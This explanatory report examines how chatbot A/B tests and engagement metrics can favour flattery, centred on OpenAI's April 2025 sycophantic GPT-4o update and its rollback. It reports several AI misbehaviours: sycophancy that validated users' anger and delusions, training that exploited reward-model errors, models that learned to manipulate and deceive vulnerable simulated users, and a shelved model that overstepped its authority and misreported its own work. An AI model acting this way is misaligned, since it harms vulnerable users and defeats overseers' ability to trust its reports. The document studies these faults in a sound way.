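With a 5% significance threshold, a change that has no effect has a 2.5% chance of being declared a winner, because only improvements count as wins. Kohavi and colleagues report that roughly 10% of ideas succeed at companies such as Netflix and Booking.com. At that rate, if a test has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), 22% of winners are false, meaning they are not real improvements. If the test is so small that its power is only 20%, more than half of winners are false. The measured gain of a winner also tends to exceed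 its true gain.

Reported gains can be extremely small. *SERM* (2026) reports that a change to a search system increased the share of users who returned within 14 days by 0.0359%. The probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large was 0.0278, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. If about half of users normally returned, a test would need more than 30 million people per group, by the rule of thumb, to detect such a gain reliably.

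Meta's chatbot tests succeeded far more often. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch in July 2024 beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Gains that large are much less likely to be luck. Meta was also improving a new product, and each version combined many changes that had already done well in offline tests.

The exception, version 12, shows why developers test on live users. Meta's *reward model*, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%. With real users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

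### Why a week can be too short

Sigerson and colleagues report that experiments typically last between three days and three months. Some chatbot tests are shorter. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrites a chatbot's system prompt and tests up to three new versions against the current best for about 48 hours, judging them by how many users return the next day. Writing the new prompts takes about an hour and costs about $66, so testing takes up most of the time. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running a test for at least one full week, and preferably several, because people behave differently at weekends.

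Even a week-long test can give misleading results if users are still adjusting. Curiosity may raise use for a few days (a *novelty effect*), or people may need time to get used to a change (a *primacy effect*). Other effects build up slowly. On social media, a change in what users see can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of it. Detecting that fraction takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

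A *long-term holdout* keeps a random group on the old version for months or years after launch, to measure effects that a short test can miss. Facebook ran one in which some users saw a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, including those that pushed down clickbait. After a month these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, so a one-month test would have supported removing the rules. After two years they were less active.

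Such reversals seem to be rare. Netflix researchers found that two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of 200 tests. But the workshop's experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Flattery is plausibly such a change, since it pleases users at first but may reduce their trust later. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. They also note that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because long-term experiments are expensive.

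To run a holdout, the developer must keep an old model running, deny some users a better one, and separate the effects of every update released in the meantime. *SQR* (2018), a guide to staged rollouts, found that companies often leave holdouts running for a long time and learn nothing, and recommended them only where users may respond differently over time. A chatbot that remembers past conversations fits that description. But a holdout that tracks only return visits would still miss some harms. According to the Times, some of the people ChatGPT harmed in 2025 used it for many hours every day. Each of their visits would have counted in the new version's favour.

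### From test to rollout

Developers usually release the winning version in stages, so that they can stop if something breaks. Software for this lets a company switch a version on for a chosen share of users, compare groups, and switch it off again. OpenAI bought Statsig, one of the main suppliers of this software, in a deal announced on 2 September 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* that the price was $1.1 billion, all in shares.

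OpenAI was already a customer of Statsig, an A/B testing platform, when it announced that it was buying the company. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) credits the platform with a central role in how OpenAI ships products and says that Raji, Statsig's founder, will lead engineering for ChatGPT and Codex. The purchase suggests that OpenAI expected to run many more tests, but it doesn't show which metrics the company uses.

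### Should users know that they are in a test?

Unlike people who choose between two answers on their screen, people whom a developer has quietly moved to a new model usually can't see that something is being compared. Kohavi and Longbotham offer two questions for judging whether such a test is ethical: whether the company could ship the change to everyone without a test, and whether a newspaper report about the test would cause a public relations problem. The first question rests on the argument that every launch is already an experiment, only a badly controlled one. If a company needs no permission to change a product for all its users, it seems odd to require permission to change it for a few.

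That argument's weakness is that it takes the company's launch standards for granted. OpenAI shipped the flattering GPT-4o to everyone, so its test would have passed the first question, though it would probably have failed the second. Kohavi and Longbotham also point to medical research, where it matters whether a study risks substantial harm and whether experts are genuinely unsure which option is better. They mention a Facebook experiment that changed the emotional tone of users' news feeds, which many people considered unethical. A chatbot that gives personal advice could affect its users at least as much. A commenter on Slashdot's summary wanted AI companies to prove that their products are safe and then obtain informed consent, by which he meant more than a link to the terms of service.

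Telling people which version they have could change how they rate it. Medical researchers avoid this by telling patients that they are in a trial but not which treatment they receive, and a chatbot developer could do the same. In May 2025 OpenAI said that it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. These users would clearly have consented, but volunteers are likely to be keener and more experienced than the average user, so their reactions would be a poorer guide to everyone else's. In the same post, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to released versions, but it did not commit to telling people when they are part of a random test.

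## Why did OpenAI release a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and then withdraw it?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o won its A/B test, but the company began withdrawing it three days after it reached all users. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts that week, and in November the New York Times published employees' recollections. OpenAI and the employees agree that some staff had doubts before the launch and that the company went ahead because users liked the model, but they differ on how specific those doubts were.

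### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman announced on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. OpenAI later said it had been wrong not to announce the update proactively and explained that it had expected a fairly subtle change, although Altman had presented the new personality as a selling point.

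Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away. ChatGPT was telling people that they were geniuses, and when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fault is usually called *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

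OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's answers than changes in post-training. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday every user had an older version of the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

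Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that thumbs-up ratings or return visits fell while the update was live. When OpenAI withdrew it, the update may still have been ahead on the measures that led to its release. By then hundreds of millions of people had access to the model and could compare its answers in public, which a small test group scattered among ordinary users could not easily do.

### Why the model flattered people

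In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on the Tuesday of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave a longer, more technical explanation on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured.

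OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The thumbs data had seemed a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people have little reason to press thumbs-down on a flattering answer. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Several training changes that each look harmless can together make a model flattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 10 points below a candid one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 4 points. The flattering answer still scores 6 points lower with one change and 2 points lower with two. With all three, it scores 2 points higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattering answers more common. An engineer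 who tested the changes singly or in pairs would have seen nothing wrong.

That explains why the model was flattering but not why OpenAI released it. OpenAI also tested the merged model as a whole, and could have found the flattery then.

The new reward signal probably wasn't the only cause. Altman wrote that weekend that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic, which implicates at least one earlier version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before the April update existed, Altman and other leaders had also received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

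The earlier lean may have come from training on users' choices between answers. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before it added the thumbs data. OpenAI's first post supports this, since it described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes a model's behaviour, while its second post called the April signal additional. The ratings may have entered training in some weaker form before April and as a direct reward afterwards.

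Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. The April update was in general use for only about four days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions, including the one OpenAI had restored as the safer choice.

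### How the model passed its tests

According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations before the launch generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that it "felt" slightly off. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

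The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same measure. If people tend to reward agreement, the training makes the model more agreeable and the test counts that as an improvement.

A win with users could even have been grounds for more suspicion. Suppose that one candidate in ten is too flattering. Expert testers object to 80% of the flattering candidates and 20% of the sound ones, and 90% of the flattering candidates win their A/B test, against 60% of the sound ones. For a candidate that draws objections and then wins with users, the odds that it is too flattering are

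$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

or a probability of 40%. The testers' objection alone would have raised the probability from 10% to 31%, and the A/B win pushes it higher. The figures are invented, and the sum treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. But the win counts against the candidate whenever flattering models win more often than sound ones.

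OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching the update despite its testers' concerns. Vibe checks depend on taste, and a handful of designers may dislike a manner that most users enjoy. If vague unease could stop a launch that had passed every measured test, almost any change of tone could be blocked. OpenAI framed the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and the answer to that question was not obvious.

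OpenAI could also have delayed the launch briefly to measure flattery. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes in the previous section, scoring about 300 answers from each version is enough to detect a rise in flattering answers from 5% to 10%. The hard part would have been agreeing on what counts as flattery, but users found the new model's flattery so blatant that even a crude definition might have worked. OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

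### Where the Times account differs

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite warning from OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and did the vibe check on HH. Although the team had spent years making the chatbot warmer, one member told the reporters that it had found HH off, because HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

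OpenAI gave a milder account. It said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The two accounts overlap, since "over-the-top language" is a complaint about tone and a manager could have recorded it as one. OpenAI may also have meant that nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy. But it is hard to see why the team would have had a channel devoted to sycophancy if testers never named it, unless the team created the channel after the launch. The Times gives no date for the channel, but mentions it before describing the decision.

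If the testers had only a vague feeling, better tests would have solved most of the problem. If they had named the fault, OpenAI already had the information it needed, and the problem was whose judgement counted. People who turned out to be right probably remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and a company has every reason to describe a warning it ignored as vague. The main account still holds, because OpenAI admitted that it had put user data ahead of its own testers. The Decoder also writes that management overrode an internal team for the sake of engagement, but it is summarising the Times, so it isn't independent evidence.

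The accounts also differ on which user data led to the release. OpenAI cited positive signals from people who had tried the model and did not mention return visits in connection with this launch. The Times attributes the claim about HH's daily return visits to four employees but printed no figure from any of them. ChatGPT has enough users that a gain of half a percentage point would be easy to detect, so HH could have beaten the other versions by only a small margin.

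Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that measuring how often people used it had been controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023. Researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and asked why use mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it, saying people come back to a useful tool. That is often true, but return rates don't show whether people came back to HH because it was useful or because it flattered them.

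The Times is more critical than OpenAI of the lack of a sycophancy test. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI's launch process still had nothing similar three years later. OpenAI was already working on such tests and decided after the rollback to speed up that work.

### What OpenAI promised

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, let more users test models before launch, and offer a choice of default personalities. On 2 May, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases run an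 opt-in alpha phase. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

#### Measuring sycophancy

Of OpenAI's promises, the one to measure sycophancy has the best evidence of being kept. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It then tested the finished models on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, a method that had missed the problem in April. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o.

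OpenAI published the percentage falls but not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many flattering answers remained. It compared GPT-5 with "the most recent GPT-4o model", which was probably GG with a revised system prompt, since OpenAI's release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's launch, an adjustment to its instructions about generating images. That model was already too flattering, which made it easier to improve on. OpenAI does not specify whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test scores. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned which flattering answers that grader misses.

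OpenAI later widened the tests to related problems. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. By April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was using simulated users who hold long, difficult conversations with the model about mental health, reliance and self-harm. These tests count every reply, whereas the standard ones had judged only the last, so a model that goes wrong halfway through a conversation and then recovers no longer passes.

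Researchers outside OpenAI have also found progress. A study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results are more persuasive than OpenAI's own, although both studies concern vulnerable users more than everyday flattery.

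#### Blocking launches over behaviour

There is less evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise to block launches. It compared GPT-5's sycophancy scores with those of earlier models but named no score that would have stopped the release. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that, on typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of some misaligned behaviours than its predecessor and lower rates of others. The rate of invented facts seemed to have risen, but the company suspected that its method of removing personal details had produced false alarms, and it released the model.

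The clearest public case of a model blocked over its behaviour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, more than sixteen months after the promise. The model overstepped its authority and misreported its own work. Both are faults in how a model acts as an agent, and the misreporting is close to the "deception" that OpenAI had listed in 2025. There has been no public test of whether OpenAI would now hold back a model whose only fault was flattery.

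#### Alpha testers and announcements

OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", and it announced none in its release notes through the end of May 2026. It did collect feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5. Complaints from partners who test a model on their own work are useful, but those partners are unlikely to notice how the model affects people who regularly confide in it.

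OpenAI's announcements improved more. The notes since May 2025 record several small changes of style that OpenAI might once have made without telling users. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as ending an answer by hinting at one more thing the user would never believe. This was another form of HH's tendency to prolong conversations, and this time OpenAI described the fault when it fixed it. OpenAI recorded other changes late. The only entry about the January 2026 cut in GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time is dated 4 February. OpenAI has done least to keep its promise to explain known limitations. Among the small updates up to May 2026, only one, to ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, came with such an explanation.

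#### Long-term satisfaction

OpenAI has never published how it now weighs long-term satisfaction against immediate approval. It did deliver the promised choice of personalities, and by late 2025 customers could pick a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" ChatGPT. The rest of the promise looked harder to keep that autumn. Some users found the less flattering GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, telling them that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. One of his goals was the 5% rise in daily active users, a measure closely related to the return rate on which HH had won.

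## What kind of model do engagement and satisfaction metrics favour?

Turley set a target of 5% more daily users without specifying why people should come back. They may find ChatGPT more *useful*, meaning they more often get what they came for. They may *like* its answers more as they read them, whether or not the answers help. Or they may form a *habit* of opening it without needing anything, as people do with social media.

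A candidate model can gain on engagement and satisfaction metrics in several ways. If it fixes a spreadsheet formula on the first try, the user is likely to bring it the next one. If it praises a weak business plan, it may earn a thumbs-up and another visit. If it ends every answer by hinting at something more, people keep replying and start checking in. The developer's records don't distinguish between these return visits.

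The change in any one person's behaviour can also be tiny. If ChatGPT's weekly users opened it on 3.5 days a week on average (an invented figure), a 5% rise in daily users would take 0.175 more days per person per week, or about one extra day every six weeks. Few people would notice the change, let alone know the reason for it. Researchers have to measure something besides use to tell usefulness, liking and habit apart.

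### Flattery earns better ratings

The clearest evidence on what users like comes from experiments on personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document.

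People on a forum for judging others may be harsher than most, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they used paid crowd workers as the comparison.

In a live experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed their actions, and half got one that challenged them. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

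In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a single written reply, either flattering or critical. Participants rated the flattering reply up to 15% higher for quality, but it reduced their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

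If a developer had A/B tested these two chatbots, the flattering one would probably have received higher ratings and perhaps more return visits. The harm fell partly on the other person in the dispute, who may not use the chatbot, and ordinary product metrics don't measure effects on that person.

The experiments are a limited guide to launches. Participants reported an intention to return, and people often don't do what they intend. Cheng and colleagues also compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Two candidates for release are usually much more alike than those two chatbots, so the effect would be smaller. It could still decide a launch, because a large A/B test can detect small differences.

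#### Is a friendly tone to blame?

A friendly tone may not make up for agreeing with users less. Cheng and colleagues tested part of this idea by writing the same advice in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone alone had no significant effect on how highly people rated the answer, whether they would return, or how they judged the dispute, but people did respond to being told that they were right.

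Training a model to be warm may make it more likely to agree with users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. So a developer who picks the friendlier of two candidates may be picking the less accurate one, and rewriting its replies in a cooler style would not correct the errors.

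#### Whether users' preferences create flattery

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of several models whose developers have published the whole training process. It traces most of the sycophancy to pre-training and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Both come before training on preferences, which challenges the explanation that chatbots flatter people because users give flattering answers a thumbs-up. On the study's account, blaming users lets developers off too lightly, since developers choose the examples and tend to gain from the extra engagement.

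This is good evidence about the models studied, because the researchers could inspect each stage of training, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' ratings before the flattering update of April 2025. Which stage produced the flattery matters less when a developer is choosing among finished candidates, because a trial on users will tend to favour the more flattering one.

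### Longer conversations and returning users

Companion apps, which offer AI characters to talk to, were quick to optimise for engagement. Chai Research, which runs an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published the results of a series of A/B tests on it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

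The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had further trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four answers. A much smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai could therefore change which answers users saw by changing only the reward model.

The reward models were trained on records of earlier conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after an answer. Another predicted whether the user would not press the button for a different answer, and a third predicted both together. Chai tested each one on a separate group of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

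| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that prolonged conversations the most brought back the fewest people, though still more than using no reward model. Asking for a different answer is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction, so avoiding bad answers seems to have kept more people than prolonging each chat. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between 12% and 25% is reasonably clear, but the gap between 25% and 30% is uncertain.

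A developer who chose among these three versions by conversation length would have picked the one that was worst at bringing people back. Irvine and colleagues present length as a proxy for engagement and write that gains in length translate into retention, but their own table gives that claim little support.

Star ratings had a different weakness. Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while reward models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9–10%. When most ratings are the maximum, the few low ratings provide most of the information, but flattering answers rarely get them.

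The paper is rough in places, with some results left as "X%", and it gives retention only as a relative change. If 10% of users normally returned on day 30, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%. Chai also didn't measure how its users fared. Return visits may be a fair measure of success for an entertainment app, but a user who enjoys the stories and one who has stopped seeing friends could return equally often.

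### When a few users account for the gain

Average gains can also come from a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

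Suppose the same thing happened in a product. Two per cent of users are vulnerable, and a new version raises the share of them who return each day from 50% to 75%. Nobody else changes. Across all users, the return rate rises by

$$0.02 \times 25 = 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

from 50% to 50.5%. An A/B test with 160,000 users per group would usually detect that rise and count it as a win. Meanwhile a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see about two with vulnerable users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none at all. The reviewer would probably report that the new version behaves well.

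Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so their experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it. Reinforcement learning also optimises much more strongly than choosing among a handful of candidates does (a later section covers how much more). But they warned about training directly on user feedback five months before OpenAI shipped a model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the risk was known.

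Developers would benefit from looking separately at the users whose behaviour changed most. In the example, a developer that saw a 25-point jump in one small group and no change elsewhere would have good reason to read those users' conversations, with suitable privacy protection, before launching.

### Time spent and loneliness

The largest relevant trial provides mixed evidence on whether habitual use is harmful in itself, so developers cannot simply treat heavy use as a warning sign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them different configurations, including text and voice, and tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

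The assigned configurations made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Participants weren't especially heavy users on average. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports 31,857 conversations in the trial, which works out at just over one per person per day.

Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial cannot determine whether loneliness or heavy use came first. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot for company, or a chatbot may take up time that they would have spent with others. A similar doubt applies to research by Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues on users of the companion app Character.AI. According to the newsletter report *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, people who chatted more often and shared more about themselves reported lower well-being. To separate cause from effect,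 a trial would have to vary the amount of use at random, for instance by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to cut down.

Finding no difference between configurations is evidence only against large effects. By the sample-size rule used for A/B tests, a trial with 981 people in, say, three equal groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. It could have missed a smaller harm, which could still affect a great many ChatGPT users. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's friendships to change.

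More use is therefore weak evidence for or against a candidate version. A version that light users turn to slightly more often may simply be better. If the extra use comes from people who already spend hours a day on the chatbot, the version deserves a closer look, because problems cluster in that group, even if nobody has proved that the chatbot causes them.

### The chat product and the programming interface behave differently

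Most outside researchers test models through the *API*, the programming interface that software developers use, because it lets them automate the tests. Almost everyone else uses the models through an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models behave the same way in both.

Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the app and through the API, with 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark. The messages covered conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudo-science. Another language model played the user for 20 turns in each of the 56 conversations, and research assistants copied messages to and from the app by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery, escalating the emotion or treating a delusion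 as true.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app version suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app version behaved somewhat worse. Researchers therefore can't estimate what users see by applying a standard correction to API results.

OpenAI's documentation describes these API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, so the difference probably comes from other parts of the app, such as the system prompt, filters, and software that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. Some of the difference may be chance, since each condition had 14 conversations.

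GPT-5's behaviour through the API also changed over time. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these prompts. By early October, under the same name, the ratio had roughly reversed.

The comparison that matters most to users is between the two models in the app, where GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o. This fits OpenAI's report that it had cut sycophancy, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one flattering remark per reply.

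A model can give bad advice and still score well on engagement, as one GPT-4o conversation shows. As the simulated user dwelt on a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, then a fake official denial, and then more documents for "a whole little dossier folder". Each offer fed the user's suspicion and gave them a reason to send another message. A developer who judged versions by conversation length would have counted this exchange in GPT-4o's favour.

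The audit is small, and its graders agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which excluded memory of past conversations, a feature OpenAI had found sometimes made sycophancy worse. Even so, the main lesson for developers is to test the complete product for these faults in long conversations, and to repeat the test after each update.

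### What developers say they are aiming for

On 4 August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, "Our goal isn’t to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because a return showed that ChatGPT was useful.

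Turley's October target doesn't on its face contradict the August post. Someone who uses ChatGPT for a minute and someone who uses it for hours each count as one daily user, so the target doesn't directly reward long sessions. OpenAI had also said publicly that it tracked whether people came back each day.

In August the company treated return visits as a sign of usefulness, but in October it made increasing them a goal. A team trying to increase return visits will look for whatever increases them, and that spring's flattering model had already shown that warmth and agreement could.

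OpenAI also argued in August that its interests match its users', since people who find ChatGPT helpful will want to subscribe. That is a better incentive than selling attention to advertisers, where every extra minute is worth money, but it could still reward flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also trusted the flattering chatbot 6–9% more, and people presumably pay for advisers they trust.

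Companies that offer AI characters are more direct. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, with 30-day retention as the overall goal. Meta's breadth and depth metrics for its character chatbots are similar. This is reasonable for an entertainment product, where people come for the conversation. But people also use general assistants as companions and bring real problems to companion characters, so the same metric means different things for different users of one product.

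### When a return visit is a good sign

Critics tend to underestimate the case for engagement metrics. People can choose among chatbots, many of them free, so a chatbot that wastes their time should lose them. In the trial of coding agents described earlier, the same model did best on use, satisfaction and saved code.

Chai's tests also suggest that basic quality affects engagement. Delaying each answer by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Chai got its best retention from reward models that steered away from answers people disliked.

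Flattery can also drive users away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT users write about sycophancy, includes an account of someone who stopped using AI for emotional matters. Other users thought the company had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them engaged. Users who believe this are probably more likely to leave.

What these metrics favour depends largely on whether users can check the answers. Users find out when a program crashes or a train time is wrong, but they have no similar way to check advice about a quarrel with a sister. Participants in the flattery experiments often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who believe this will return because the advice seemed useful, and the developer will record them as satisfied users.

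This is a reason to split return rates by what people were doing, since a single average can hide opposite movements. Suppose a third of users mainly write code, a third mainly want personal advice, and the rest do other things. A new version loses half a percentage point of return visits among the coders, gains a full point among those seeking advice, and changes nothing for the rest. A test with around 1.4 million users per group would detect the overall gain of about 0.17 points as a win, even though the coders, the only group that could easily check the answers, returned more often to the old version.

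### Measures that look beyond the moment

Developers could ask people for a rating later, say a week or a month after the conversation. By the time people give these *delayed ratings*, a plan may have failed or a code change may have broken something, and the pleasure of a compliment has usually worn off. Most people ignore surveys, though. If one user in ten replies, getting 160,000 ratings per group takes 1.6 million users per group. People who gave up on the product are also the least likely to reply, which inflates the average rating of whichever version drove them away.

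A deeper problem is that flattery may change the views of the person giving the rating. If a chatbot persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, the user may still think a month later that the advice was excellent. Delayed ratings therefore help most when later events show users that they were wrong, and least with the personal advice that causes the most concern.

#### Measuring well-being

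Developers could also ask users about their lives rather than about the chatbot. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, traces sycophancy to short-term ratings that reward affirmation. It argues that this pressure makes a model lose the distinction between comforting someone and endorsing what they believe. A developer could add survey questions on loneliness or dependence to its A/B tests, like those in the OpenAI–MIT trial. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 40,000 completed surveys per group. A product as large as ChatGPT could collect that many, and the test would be more than ten times as sensitive as the trial.

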